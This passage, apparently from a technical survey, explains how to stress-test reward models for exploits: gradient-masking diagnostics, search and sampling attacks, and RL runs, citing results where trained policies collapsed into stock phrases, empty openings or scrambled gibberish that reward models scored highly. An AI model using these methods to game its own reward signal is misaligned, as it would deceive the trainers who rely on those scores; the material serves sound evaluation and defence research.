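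Some of the improvement in the penalized image-quality scorers is therefore probably real. None of these studies included a search with thousands of queries on one of those scorers, which would be the most direct way to find out how much of it is real.

### Measuring the amount of masking

The warning signs are mostly yes-or-no tests, but masking varies in degree. Tramèr and colleagues used three measurements that work equally well for a reward model.

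The most useful is the share of the best known gain that a single gradient step achieves. For a reward model, this is

$$\frac{\text{gain from one gradient step}}{\text{largest gain from any attack}},$$

with the same $\epsilon$ for both. Their version used the classifier's loss in place of the reward and an iterative attack to estimate the maximum.

| Network | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training | Training with examples from other networks |
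|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 19% | 7% | 13–18% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 17% | 8% | 14% |

Even the ordinary networks' ratios are far from 100%, so a reward model's ratio means little without a comparison. A sensible comparison is the same model's ratio before hardening.

The second measurement is the cosine similarity between the changes produced by one step and by many steps. One-step adversarial training of Inception v3 lowered it from 0.13 to 0.02.

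The third is the gradient's length, which is hard to interpret on its own. In the same comparison it rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which at least rules out a flat loss. Gomes likewise expects masked networks to have longer gradients, because the loss rises sharply near the image. But a staircase or a saturated sigmoid masks the gradient by shrinking it, and a gradient penalty is designed to shrink it. An unusually long or short gradient is therefore worth investigating.

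That closer look can be a plot of the score along the gradient's direction, using the same numbers as the finite-difference test. Gomes plotted the loss this way for several classifiers. The loss rose quickly and stayed high in undefended networks, and rose slowly in robust ones. In masked networks, it rose sharply very close to the image and then fell, so a full-sized step overshot the peak.

Gomes concludes that some measurements of this kind track the extent of masking and require much less computation than strong attacks. But the ratio and the cosine similarity both need an estimate of the best possible attack, which testers usually get from a gradient attack with many steps. If masking defeats that attack too, both measurements may wrongly suggest that the gradients can be trusted.

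### Why a clean checklist is not enough

Athalye and colleagues warned that their five signs might not cover every case, but many researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence didn't mask its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) refuted this with a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

Their example was Parametric Noise Injection, a defence that adds random noise inside a network and learns how much to add. Its inventors had reported none of the five signs. When Popovic and colleagues added it to a network that already had adversarial training, accuracy under a ten-step attack rose from 50.9% to 60.6%. They then averaged 25 gradients at every step of the attack, so that the noise largely cancelled out, and accuracy fell to 44.5%, below the 50.9% of the network without noise. All sixteen noisy networks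 they tried, across two architectures and two attack strengths, did worse than their noiseless counterparts under the averaged ten-step attack.

The five signs can miss this because they depend on attacks ranking in the wrong order, with weaker ones beating stronger ones. The noise weakened the gradient but left it usable, so an attack with many steps could still beat a single step, and a white-box attack could still beat a black-box one, even though both white-box attacks performed well below their potential. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an averaged-gradient attack, but caution that it may not catch everything either. Any reward model that uses dropout, random crops or noise when it scores an output needs this sixth test.

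An attack can also fail because its gradient calculation leaves out the defence. In the benchmark by Gushchin and colleagues, one defence mirrored each image before scoring it. Attacks computed without the mirroring moved the score by 9.8% of its range, compared with 60.3% for undefended scorers, which made mirroring look like one of the best defences. Attacks that included the mirroring in the gradient calculation moved the score by 88.3%. A tester should therefore run every attack through the complete scoring code.

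Masking can go unnoticed even when a defence uses no randomness or preprocessing. Gomes tested a defence called Feature Scatter, which kept 71.5% accuracy under a one-step attack, 67.5% under a many-step attack and 67% under the black-box attack. Accuracy fell to zero when the size of the change was unlimited, as it should. The only suspicious sign was that accuracy fell rather little when the attack was allowed larger changes, yet AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 39%. Each comparison compares one attack with another, so if both fail to a similar degree, the model looks robust.

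## Attacking the reward model by search, without gradients

A search that only compares scores doesn't use gradients, so a bad gradient can't make it fail. But without a gradient to guide it, the search may need a hundred thousand scores for a single prompt, and stopping too early can make a weak reward model look robust.

### What search revealed about image classifiers

At about the same time as Athalye and colleagues, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, reached similar conclusions, partly by attacking classifiers without gradients. They proposed a measure of how much an attack misses. If $L(\theta)$ is a classifier's average loss on the worst permitted inputs and $\hat L(\theta,f)$ is its average loss on the inputs that an attack $f$ finds, then

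$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta,f) = L(\theta)-\hat L(\theta,f).$$

Nobody can compute $L(\theta)$ exactly, but any stronger attack gives a lower bound on it, and therefore on the obscurity. For a reward model, the equivalent of obscurity is the gap in score between the highest-scoring exploit that exists and the highest-scoring one the attack finds.

Their search method, SPSA, estimates a slope from pairs of scores. It picks a random direction $v$ whose $D$ entries are all $+1$ or $-1$, moves the input a distance $\delta$ both ways along it, and computes

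$$g = \frac{f(x+\delta v)-f(x-\delta v)}{2\delta}\,v.$$

The attack averages many such estimates, takes a step, and moves the image back if it has gone beyond the permitted distance. It doesn't need $f$ to have a derivative. On the staircase from earlier, $\lfloor x\rfloor$ at 0.5, the estimated slope is 1 with $\delta=0.5$ and 0 with $\delta=0.1$, so the probe has to be wide enough to reach another stair.

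| Defence | Accuracy under a weak attack | Stronger attack | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 75% | SPSA | 10% |
| Guided denoiser | 75% | Gradients through the whole system | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 36% | Gradients averaged over the randomness | 1% |
| Adversarial training | 47% | SPSA | 51% |

SPSA broke the two defences whose gradients were missing or vanished. A properly computed gradient was enough to break the other two defences that failed. Adversarial training is a useful control. Against it, SPSA did slightly worse than the ordinary gradient attack, and the share of images on which SPSA succeeded and the gradient attack failed was only 0.2%. When search finds almost nothing that the gradient attack missed, the gradient is probably reliable for finding attacks.

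The same experiments show how much the result of a search depends on its budget. Uesato and colleagues attacked an undefended ImageNet classifier for up to 300 steps. Its accuracy fell to 29% with 256 slope estimates per step, 2% with 2,048, and 0% with 8,192. A tester who had stopped at 256 would have thought the network was much more robust than it was.

The reason is the number of dimensions. If the true gradient has length 1, the average of $n$ estimates has a cosine similarity with it of about

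$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+D-1}}.$$

For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, this is 0.04 with 256 estimates and 0.23 with 8,192.

### The methods, from cheap to expensive

All the methods below avoid the target's own gradient. They differ in which outputs they can reach and in what can still stop them.

| Method | What it needs | Masking it gets past | What can still defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | A policy, and a judgement of every high scorer | Missing, vanishing or saturated gradients | Exploits the policy almost never writes |
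| Best-of-n | A policy, and a judgement of each winner | The same | Tied scores, or lucky scores from a noisy scorer |
| Local edits with beam search | A starting text and up to 100,000 or so scores | The same, and gradients lost at the choice of tokens | Plateaus that no single edit can leave |
| Substitutions from a language model | The same, and a second language model | The same | Exploits made of unnatural text |
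| Evolutionary search | Thousands of scores and well-chosen changes | The same, and ripples or stairs narrower than the changes | Changes of the wrong size or kind |
| Finite differences | A continuous input and up to a million or more scores | Ripples and stairs narrower than the probe, and random scoring if averaged | Very large inputs |
| Transfer | A similar reward model with good gradients | Any masking in the target | Differences between the two models |

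For very short outputs, a tester can score every possibility. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models to score every possible one-token reply to the question of what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. That took about 128,000 scores for each model built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for each built on Gemma. Because this search can't miss a high-scoring one-token reply, it is a good check on a gradient-guided attack. If the attack can't find a one-token reply near the top of the ranking, its gradients are unreliable.

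A Gemma vocabulary allows 65 billion two-token replies, so Christian and colleagues switched to a gradient-guided search for longer replies. The gradient was clearly useful on one small model, where the best single token scored 4.6 and the search found a three-token reply, consisting of "LIFE" and some formatting marks, that scored 9.4.

Longer outputs usually call for sampling. Best-of-n sampling is easy to run on any reward model, and it finds exploits. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small Llama model write up to 512 answers to each question and a reward model choose one. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of the chosen answers peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Accuracy fell because the reward model gave its highest scores to atypical wrong answers.

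A tester needs only one large batch to draw such a curve. Sort $N$ samples by reward, from lowest to highest, and let $J_i$ be the reference judgement of the $i$th. The expected judgement of the best of $n$ is then

$$\sum_{i=n}^{N}\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\,J_i .$$

If the curve falls as $n$ grows, the reward model has exploits that ordinary sampling can find. A curve that keeps rising is weaker evidence that the model resists exploitation, because best-of-n makes an output at most $n$ times as likely as it is under the policy, and so can miss exploits that the policy rarely produces. If the scorer uses random crops or dropout, the winners need to be scored again with fresh randomness, because noise of standard deviation $s$ will put the best of 1,000 equally good outputs about $3.2s$ above average.

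A tester can also use the reward model to guide sampling token by token. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang take the policy's most likely next tokens, score the text so far with each one added, and choose the token with the best combination of score and probability. To find bad answers with high scores, they use a policy trained on reversed preferences. With ten candidates per token, a 300-token answer requires 3,000 scores. The method's weakness is that it scores unfinished text, which is rare in reward models' training data. Random changes and prompts based on known biases also found bad answers that the reward model overrated. These methods take less compute, so they are worth trying first, but they failed to find good answers that the reward model underrated.

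### How far a sampling budget goes

If the policy produces an exploit with probability $p$, the chance of seeing at least one in $n$ independent samples is

$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

The last column is for a reinforcement learning run of 1,000 steps with 512 samples each.

| Probability of an exploit | 1,000 samples | 5,000 samples | 512,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 63% | 99.3% | Over 99.9% |
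| 0.0001 | 10% | 39% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.00001 | 1% | 5% | 99.4% |
| 0.000001 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 40% |

A search of 5,000 samples will almost certainly find an exploit that appears once in a thousand outputs. It has a 95% chance of missing one that appears once in 100,000 outputs, but a long training run will almost certainly sample that exploit. Training also makes high-scoring outputs more likely as it goes, which widens the difference. Finding no exploit in a small search is therefore weak evidence that long training won't find one.

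The probability also varies between prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, write the chance of at least one occurrence, with one sample for each of $n$ prompts, as

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

They find that the most susceptible prompts often account for much of the risk, so it is better to sample many prompts first and then search harder on the suspicious ones. Suppose that 1% of prompts have an exploit with probability 0.1 and the rest have none, so the average is again 0.001. A thousand samples from one random prompt will find an exploit only 1% of the time. Ten samples from each of 100 prompts will find one 48% of the time, and one sample from each of 1,000 prompts will find one 63% of the time.

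Jones and colleagues also extrapolate from small tests to large ones by measuring how likely each prompt is to produce a harmful output and fitting a curve to the ten highest probabilities. From 900 prompts, they forecast the risk at 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86% of their tests on dangerous chemical and biological information. The same approach could work for exploits, but only if the tester can measure small, nonzero probabilities.

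### Editing, mutating and borrowing

A beam search improves a text one edit at a time. It keeps several versions, makes a few variants of each, scores them all with the reward model, and continues with the best. Because the gains accumulate, it can reach texts that the policy would essentially never write. The simplest edits insert, delete or swap characters and words. A masked language model, which fills in a hidden word from its context, makes edits that read more naturally. Neither kind of edit requires the reward model's weights.

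Beam search fails if no single edit changes the score, because it then has no basis for choosing between variants. *JevBreak* (2026), which attacks a model that reports probabilities, argues that evaluators have mistaken this kind of plateau in the measured value for robustness.

Evolutionary search makes larger random changes and keeps those that help. Ran and colleagues' random-patch attack on image-quality scorers is a minimal version. For three of the four scorers, the patches started at 4% of the image's area and shrank as the search went on, so it explored broadly before refining. After 10,000 queries, the rank correlation between one scorer's output and human ratings had fallen from 0.91 to −0.28. The attack on another scorer was still improving when it ran out of queries.

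A search may fail to exploit a reward model only because the search is weak. Ran and colleagues also adapted an older random search designed for video and gave it the same number of queries as their own. On one scorer, the older search changed the score by 1% of the largest possible amount, while theirs changed it by 30%. Someone who had run only the older search could easily have concluded that the scorer was robust.

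A language model can also propose the changes. In *JevAdvBench* (2026), which attacks a decision-making model rather than a reward model, a language model receives the earlier candidates with their results and proposes 24 new edits per round. Eleven of the benchmark's methods used 381,284 queries in total, and a greedy search over characters used 633,022 alone. Budgets of this size are now practical, so a test with a few thousand queries is weak.

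Transferring an attack from a substitute model takes few queries to the target and isn't affected by masking in the target, but it works only if the two models make similar mistakes. The guided denoiser in the first table kept 75% accuracy against attacks computed on the undefended classifier, but 0% when Uesato and colleagues attacked it directly. In one of the failed transfers that Ran and colleagues measured, images made to fool one scorer achieved 2% of the largest possible change on a second scorer, while a search run directly on the second scorer achieved 34%. Language reward models also differ from one another. When Christian and colleagues had their ten models rank thousands of things and concepts, the average rank correlation between two models (Kendall's $\tau$) was only 0.55.

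### A large test on reward models

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) compared several of these attacks on reward models and on two kinds of search-engine model. They trained a three-billion-parameter reward model on human preferences, then trained versions of it to resist different attacks. They tested on 100 prompts from a standard benchmark, each with one good answer and three rejected ones, and left out any prompt on which one of the models already ranked a rejected answer first. An attack edited a rejected answer and succeeded if the edited answer scored higher than the good one.

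The three editing attacks used the same beam search. At each step, the search made 16 variants of each of 16 texts and scored all 256 variants. It then kept the best 16 texts for the next step, at most eight of which could come from the previous step. It ran for up to 512 steps, or about 131,000 scores for each answer.

Only the source of the edits differed. One attack made random changes to characters and words. Another took its replacements from ModernBERT, a masked language model. The third, HotFlip, used the reward model's gradient. If $e_a$ is the embedding of the current token and $e_b$ that of a possible replacement, the predicted gain from the swap is

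$$(e_b-e_a)\cdot\nabla_{e_a} r .$$

HotFlip uses the gradient to propose swaps, and a beam search then scores them with the reward model itself. A masked gradient would lead to poor proposals, but the search would still choose the best of them.

The table gives the success rate of each attack, with the average number of steps in parentheses. Failures count as 512 steps.

| Training against | Random text edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Language-model swaps |
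|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% (97.9) | 95.3% (93.8) | 99.3% (48.6) |
| Random text edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71.4) |
| Random text edits, high strength | 29.7% (408) | 70.0% (281) | 95.0% (106) |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76.2) |
| Gradient-guided swaps, high strength | 30.3% (403) | 42.0% (382) | 89.7% (140) |
| Small changes to embeddings | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (65.8) |
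| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (73.5) |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61.3) |
| All but paraphrases | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83.1) |

Training against gradient-guided swaps reduced that attack's success from 95.3% to 68.3%, but language-model swaps still worked on 97.0% of answers. The combined training did best overall at medium strength, but it did not further change the success of language-model swaps. None of the training reduced ordinary accuracy much. Average accuracy on two preference benchmarks was 63.3% before training and 62.9% after the combined training.

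The step counts show some progress that the success rates don't. After training against gradient-guided swaps, attacks with those swaps took an average of about 140 steps instead of 73, excluding failures. Attacks with language-model swaps nearly always worked eventually, but the successful ones took an average of about 63 steps instead of 45.

Tamber and colleagues also tested an attack that inserted an unrelated sentence into the good answer, and counted it as a success if the score rose at all. It worked only 2.33% of the time before any special training and 0.03% after the combined version of that training.

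They deliberately chose a large budget. In an appendix, they attacked a document-retrieval model with random text edits, before and after strong training against such edits.

| Search budget | Scores per text | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 texts, 8 variants each, 128 steps | 8,192 | 72.16% | 9.28% |
| 16 texts, 16 variants each, 512 steps | 131,072 | 99.66% | 78.01% |

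Training appeared to remove 87% of the successful attacks when measured with the smaller search, but only 22% with the larger one. This comparison was not repeated on a reward model, but one example suggests the same problem there. Random edits to part of a harmful answer took 4,295 changes to raise its score above that of a refusal, far more than the 512 steps allowed in the main test. The same answer took 371 swaps using the gradient and 195 using the language model.

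### Masking or narrow robustness?

Gradient-guided training appears to have caused masking, because it greatly weakened an attack that needs the gradient but barely weakened one that doesn't use it. Masking is also plausible because the training method makes a single gradient-guided swap in each answer and penalizes any rise in the score. This is much like the one-step adversarial training that caused masking in classifiers.

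But the result could also mean that the robustness is real but covers only some kinds of edit, and other rows of the table favour this explanation. Training against gradient-guided swaps also reduced the success rate of random text edits, from 93.3% to 73.7%, and to 30.3% at high strength. Random edits don't use the gradient, so masking can't explain that drop. At high strength, the gradient-guided attack still succeeded more often than random edits (42.0% against 30.3%), which would be surprising if the model's gradient were useless.

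Training against random text edits produced much the same pattern. At high strength, the success rate of gradient-guided swaps fell to 70.0%, while that of language-model swaps stayed at 95.0%. The random edits did not depend on the gradient, so training against them did not favor masking it.

Language-model swaps were also the stronger attack on the original model, where they needed about half as many steps as gradient-guided swaps. The gap can be large even without adversarial training. Tamber and colleagues attacked Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs and, as far as they know, no adversarial examples. Gradient-guided swaps succeeded against the three-billion-parameter version 68.3% of the time, and language-model swaps succeeded 89.7% of the time. The eight-billion-parameter version, though larger, was easier to attack in every way they tried.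 A black-box attack that beats a white-box one is still a reason to investigate, but here the two attacks also differ in the edits they can make.

Some successful language-model swaps may not be exploits. The test assumes that an edited answer is still worse than the good one, but nobody checked this. In the published example, the swaps turned the end of the harmful answer into warnings that the content was dangerous and illegal, although the first five steps of the instructions remained. Some of the rise in score may therefore have been justified. Random edits and gradient-guided swaps mostly produce nonsense, so this problem probably affects them less.

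Narrow robustness seems to explain more of the result than masking does. The published success rates can't rule out a contribution from masking, but an experiment that takes fairly little work could. Each attack covered 300 answers. After gradient-guided training, the gradient-guided attack failed on 95 of them and the language-model attack failed on 9, so the language-model attack succeeded on at least 86 answers where the gradient-guided attack had failed. The tester would start with these answers and discard any whose edited version really is as good as the good answer.

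For each remaining answer, the tester replays the successful swaps in order, recording how much each one actually raised the score and where it ranked by predicted gain among all the swaps available at that step. A 300-token answer and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens give about 38 million possible single-token swaps, and the search scores only 256 of them per step. The gradient-guided attack will therefore propose a swap only if it ranks very near the top. The tester repeats the measurement on the original reward model, using the same texts and swaps.

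| What the replay shows | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The swap replaces one token with several, which HotFlip can't do | The attack is too narrow, whatever the state of the gradient |
| The swap raises the score as much as before training, but its rank has fallen sharply | Training masked the gradient |
| The swap raises the score and ranked badly both before and after training | The gradient was already a poor guide to this kind of swap |
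| The swap ranks near the top after training | The gradient works, and the beam search missed a good path |

The tester can also use the trained reward model to score the 286 edited answers on which gradient-guided swaps succeeded before training. If many still score higher than the good answer, the exploits remain but the gradient no longer leads to them, which is masking. If most now score poorly, training removed at least those exploits, although there may be others of the same kind.

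Finally, the tester should run the same beam search with randomly chosen replacement tokens. This random search has the same moves and budget as the gradient-guided attack, so any difference in their results comes from the gradient. If the gradient-guided attack was clearly better than the random one before training and is no better afterwards, the gradient has stopped being useful. If it keeps its advantage while both attacks become less successful, the reward model has become harder to exploit with single-token swaps. In that case, the language-model attack is succeeding through edits that the training didn't cover.

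## Attacking the reward model with reinforcement learning

Unlike a search that starts again for every prompt, reinforcement learning builds on what it has already found, because each update changes the policy that writes the next answer. Small gains on thousands of prompts can therefore add up to text that no search from an ordinary answer would reach. Most language reward models will also face this kind of optimization in use. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) write in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* that the only known reliable way to measure a reward model's robustness had been to see how long reinforcement learning takes to start exploiting it.

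A test run needs different settings from a normal one, because normal training tries to avoid exploits and a test tries to find them.

### Settings for a test run

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the trained policy from it. The policy that maximizes the penalized reward is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

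where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting policy. An output that scores $\Delta$ more than the alternatives becomes $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ times more likely relative to them. Suppose the starting policy writes an exploit once in a million answers, and the exploit scores 1 point more than everything else. With $\beta = 0.1$, even perfect training would raise the exploit's share of answers to only about 2%. With $\beta = 0.05$, the share would be 99.8%. A tester who used the larger penalty could train for as long as they liked and rarely see the exploit.

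At any given reward, though, the penalty seems to offer little protection. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that it mainly slowed the training of image generators. When runs with and without it reached similar rewards, they showed similar exploits. A test should therefore set $\beta$ to zero or close to it. Tighkhorshid and colleagues point out that training a small set of added weights, instead of the whole model, also limits how far a policy can move. This restraint is easier to forget, and although it is useful in production, it weakens an attack.

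The tester should keep the reference judgement out of training. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained language models on mathematics problems with their own process reward model. In some runs they logged whether the answers were correct but did not include this in the reward. At about step 270, the process reward rose while correctness fell sharply. The policy had learned to write irrelevant phrases such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing.

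In another run, the correctness check was part of the reward. At step 361 the check began to accept long, highly repetitive answers as correct, and by step 365 both reward and accuracy had dropped sharply. Checking only the final answer can miss damage to the rest of the text, so someone should also read samples. Sampling also needs to be frequent, because this collapse took about five steps and Cheng and colleagues saved the policy only every 50. A hundred outputs per check is reasonable, because if 3% of outputs are exploits, the sample will include at least one 95% of the time.

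Cheng and colleagues' results also support training past the usual stopping point. After 200 steps, one policy trained only on process rewards averaged 49.3% on five mathematics benchmarks, up from 39.5% before training and slightly above the 48.3% from training on correct answers. Anyone who stopped there would probably have judged the reward model sound. The exploit appeared 70 steps later, and they saw it in every experiment that used process rewards alone. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports 3,000 steps of PPO at several KL penalties. The policies eventually exploited every reward model in that comparison, including the one designed to resist exploitation for longer.

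A tester should run the attack several times with different random seeds, because the results of reinforcement learning vary a lot between seeds. Tighkhorshid and colleagues replaced the usual loss in a method for speeding up image generators with a reinforcement-learning objective. Average image quality, measured by FID, hardly changed, but the spread between seeds grew tenfold. If a single run finds an exploit half the time, five independent runs will all miss it only about 3% of the time. The tester should also vary the starting policy, because different policies sample different outputs, and one may never come near an exploit that another finds.

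### One reward model under two attacks

Tiwari and colleagues attacked process reward models using both the models' gradients and reinforcement learning, so their work is the best available case for thinking about gradient masking. They used three open models for mathematics. Two were versions of Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which estimate at each step how likely the solution is to succeed. For these, they used the last step's score as the overall score. The third, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, is meant to identify the first error, so they used the lowest step score.

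Their gradient attack adds the same $k$ tokens to eight flawed solutions and tries to raise the average score. The problems come from the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition. Each added token starts as a distribution $p_j$ over the whole vocabulary. The Gumbel-softmax lets the gradient through, and an entropy penalty gradually pushes the distribution towards a single token. The attack maximizes

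$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} R(q_i,\tau_i\oplus e)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{k} H(p_j),$$

where $q_i$ is a question, $\tau_i$ its flawed solution, $e$ the added tokens and $H$ the entropy. The weight $\lambda$ rises from 0.0001 to 0.1 over 1,000 steps of the Adam optimizer. For Skywork, the tokens go after the solution. For Qwen, they go between the question and the solution, because tokens that come after the first wrong step cannot change that step's score.

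Tiwari and colleagues then added the finished tokens to eight solutions to 2025 competition problems, which the attack had not used. The table gives the average scores.

| Reward model and problems | No added tokens | 1 token | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B, attacked problems | 0.237 | 0.289 | 0.576 | 0.954 |
| Skywork-1.5B, new problems | 0.305 | 0.335 | 0.529 | 0.924 |
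| Skywork-7B, attacked problems | 0.287 | 0.222 | 0.352 | 0.346 |
| Skywork-7B, new problems | 0.320 | 0.261 | 0.389 | 0.377 |
| Qwen-7B, attacked problems | 0.658 | 0.355 | 0.354 | 0.437 |
| Qwen-7B, new problems | 0.287 | 0.309 | 0.282 | 0.245 |

A hundred tokens, mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore", were enough to make the smaller Skywork model score wrong solutions above 0.9. The larger Skywork model's scores changed only a little. Qwen's score went down, and Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the model "resists optimization entirely".

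Reinforcement learning gave the opposite result. A small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was trained with GRPO on the 2024 problems, with the reward model's score as the only reward. With the Qwen reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had learned to answer every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

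With Skywork-1.5B, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%, or about one of the competition's 30 problems. Skywork's score is supposed to estimate the chance of success, so a score of 0.8 is plainly wrong for this policy. Accuracy this low would otherwise be a poor reference judgement, because it has almost no room to fall.

Tiwari and colleagues tested what Skywork was rewarding by having the trained policy's solutions to new problems reworded without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained policy. They attribute the lost 0.169, or 43% of the gain, to style. Rewording ordinary solutions had lowered the larger Skywork model's score by only 0.02 on average, so the drop isn't just a general penalty for reworded text. The other 57% of the gain is the part of the exploit that survives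 rewording. It isn't evidence of better reasoning, because the policy solved so few problems.

### Was Qwen's gradient masked?

A gradient attack that fails where reinforcement learning succeeds looks like gradient masking, and two details support that reading.

The attack on Qwen ended below the score of the untouched solutions, which was 0.658. With a single token, which could be any of roughly 150,000 in the vocabulary, the attack finished at 0.355. It isn't obvious that every possible token should lower the score that much. Going from 1 token to 50 brought no improvement, which resembles the warning sign of an attack that gains nothing from a larger budget.

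The other is the rule of taking the minimum. The gradient of the total is the gradient of the lowest-scoring step, and the other steps contribute nothing. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that raising one step's score lowers others, which would make the optimizer keep switching from one step to another. Saturation could make this worse. If the step scores come from a sigmoid, a step that scores 0.001 has a slope about 250 times smaller than one that scores 0.5, so the step that the model is most confident is wrong, which the minimum always selects, also has the least usable gradient.

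The case against masking starts from what each attack was allowed to change. The token attack had to leave the flawed solution in place. If step $j$ contains the error, then whatever the attack inserts,

$$R = \min_i r_i \le r_j,$$

so it could succeed only by making the reward model accept a wrong step. The policy could throw the whole solution away. Its one sentence contains no error, and a model trained to find errors is right to find none. The exploit lay outside the set of texts that the token attack could reach, and a perfect gradient would not have led there.

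Cheng and colleagues give a similar explanation for the empty answers in their own runs. A process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so a harmless opening gets a high score whether or not a solution follows. The total is the lowest of the step scores, a rule that doesn't require the answer to be finished. They trained a different reward model and three different policies, so the weakness is not limited to Qwen's reward model. It also depends on how the step scores are combined. When they added the scores up instead, training collapsed by step 25, and the policy learned to write pages of preliminary thinking without solving anything.

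Another measurement suggests that the gradient carried some information. Tiwari and colleagues varied the inserted tokens and measured the volume under the resulting surface of scores, around both the optimized tokens and random ones. For Qwen with 100 tokens, the volume was 1.570 around the optimized tokens and 0.421 around the random ones. Random insertions therefore seem to lower Qwen's score sharply, and the attack recovered much of the drop. This would explain how a partly successful attack could still end below the score without insertions. With one token, both volumes were 1.420, so the gradient may have been no better than chance in that case.

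All of these numbers are uncertain because each is an average over only eight solutions. A single solution whose score falls from 1 to 0 lowers the average by 0.125, so the drop from 0.658 to 0.355 could come from as few as three solutions. The attack used one random seed, and Tiwari and colleagues don't report the KL penalty or the number of seeds for the GRPO runs.

The attack's settings may also partly explain the poor result. At the final entropy weight of 0.1, keeping each of 100 tokens evenly split between two candidates incurs a penalty of 6.9 points, while the score can't exceed 1. Late in the run, the objective therefore favours settling on some token over settling on a good one. The settings can't be the whole explanation, because the same schedule worked on Skywork-1.5B and the penalty with one token is only 0.07.

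The contrast with GRPO is therefore weak evidence of masking, because the two attacks can reach different outputs, and this would produce the contrast even with a perfect gradient. It is still unknown whether Qwen's gradient also failed among the outputs the token attack could reach. Repeating the token attack without the gradient, on the same eight solutions and with the same position and number of tokens, would largely answer that question.

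With one token, this search can be exhaustive. Trying every token in all eight solutions takes about 1.2 million scores, roughly as many as nine of the beam searches that Tamber and colleagues ran on single answers. If some token scores far above 0.355, the gradient attack missed it, and masking becomes the leading explanation. If none does, the attack found about the best token, and inserting text at that point lowers the score. With 100 tokens, a beam search or a policy trained to write only the inserted part could run the same check.

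In the reverse control, the tester gives the gradient attack the same freedom as the policy by letting it optimize the entire answer. The tester runs the attack at several fixed lengths, from about ten tokens upwards, because the choice of where to stop has no gradient. If the attack finds short, empty openings that score near 1, the gradient works for that exploit and the original attack was too narrow.

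If either control points to masking, the minimum is the first thing to replace. A smooth version that works on the steps' logits $\ell_i$ is

$$-T\log\sum_i e^{-\ell_i/T},$$

which sends every step a share of the gradient proportional to $e^{-\ell_i/T}$. The attack would follow this gradient, and the original rule would still decide whether it had succeeded. A jump in the attack's success after this change would mean that the minimum or the saturation had been hiding exploits.

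Skywork-7B deserves the same caution as Qwen. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that its larger size gives it some protection, but they didn't train a policy against it, so the only evidence of this is its resistance to the token attack.

### Gibberish that random sampling would have missed

An ordinary language model writes fluent text, so reinforcement learning that starts from one mostly explores fluent text. Zhang and colleagues, whose gibberish attack was described earlier, avoided this by scrambling the policy's tokens before the reward model reads them. One version replaces each token with another according to a random shuffle of the vocabulary. In the other, the policy writes with its own vocabulary and the reward model reads the same token numbers using a different vocabulary. The scrambling stays the same throughout training. GRPO updates the policy on the tokens it wrote, using the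 score of the scrambled text.

The attack needs only the reward model's final score, not its gradients or weights. Zhang and colleagues ran it against two reward models with eight billion parameters each, one built on Llama and the other on Qwen. The settings were ordinary: 10,000 prompts from real conversations, eight answers per prompt, at most 2,048 tokens per answer, a standard learning rate, and no KL penalty. They then tested the attack on 100 other prompts and compared each answer with GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

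| Text | Llama-based model, mean score | Share that beat GPT-5 | Qwen-based model, mean score | Share that beat GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Attack with mismatched vocabularies | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Attack with a shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

For the Llama-based model, best-of-$n$ sampling from random tokens alone would not reach GPT-5's average score with any practical $n$. The best and worst of eight random texts differed by 1.83 points on average, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.64 if the scores are roughly normal. GPT-5's average is then more than 30 standard deviations above the random texts' average.

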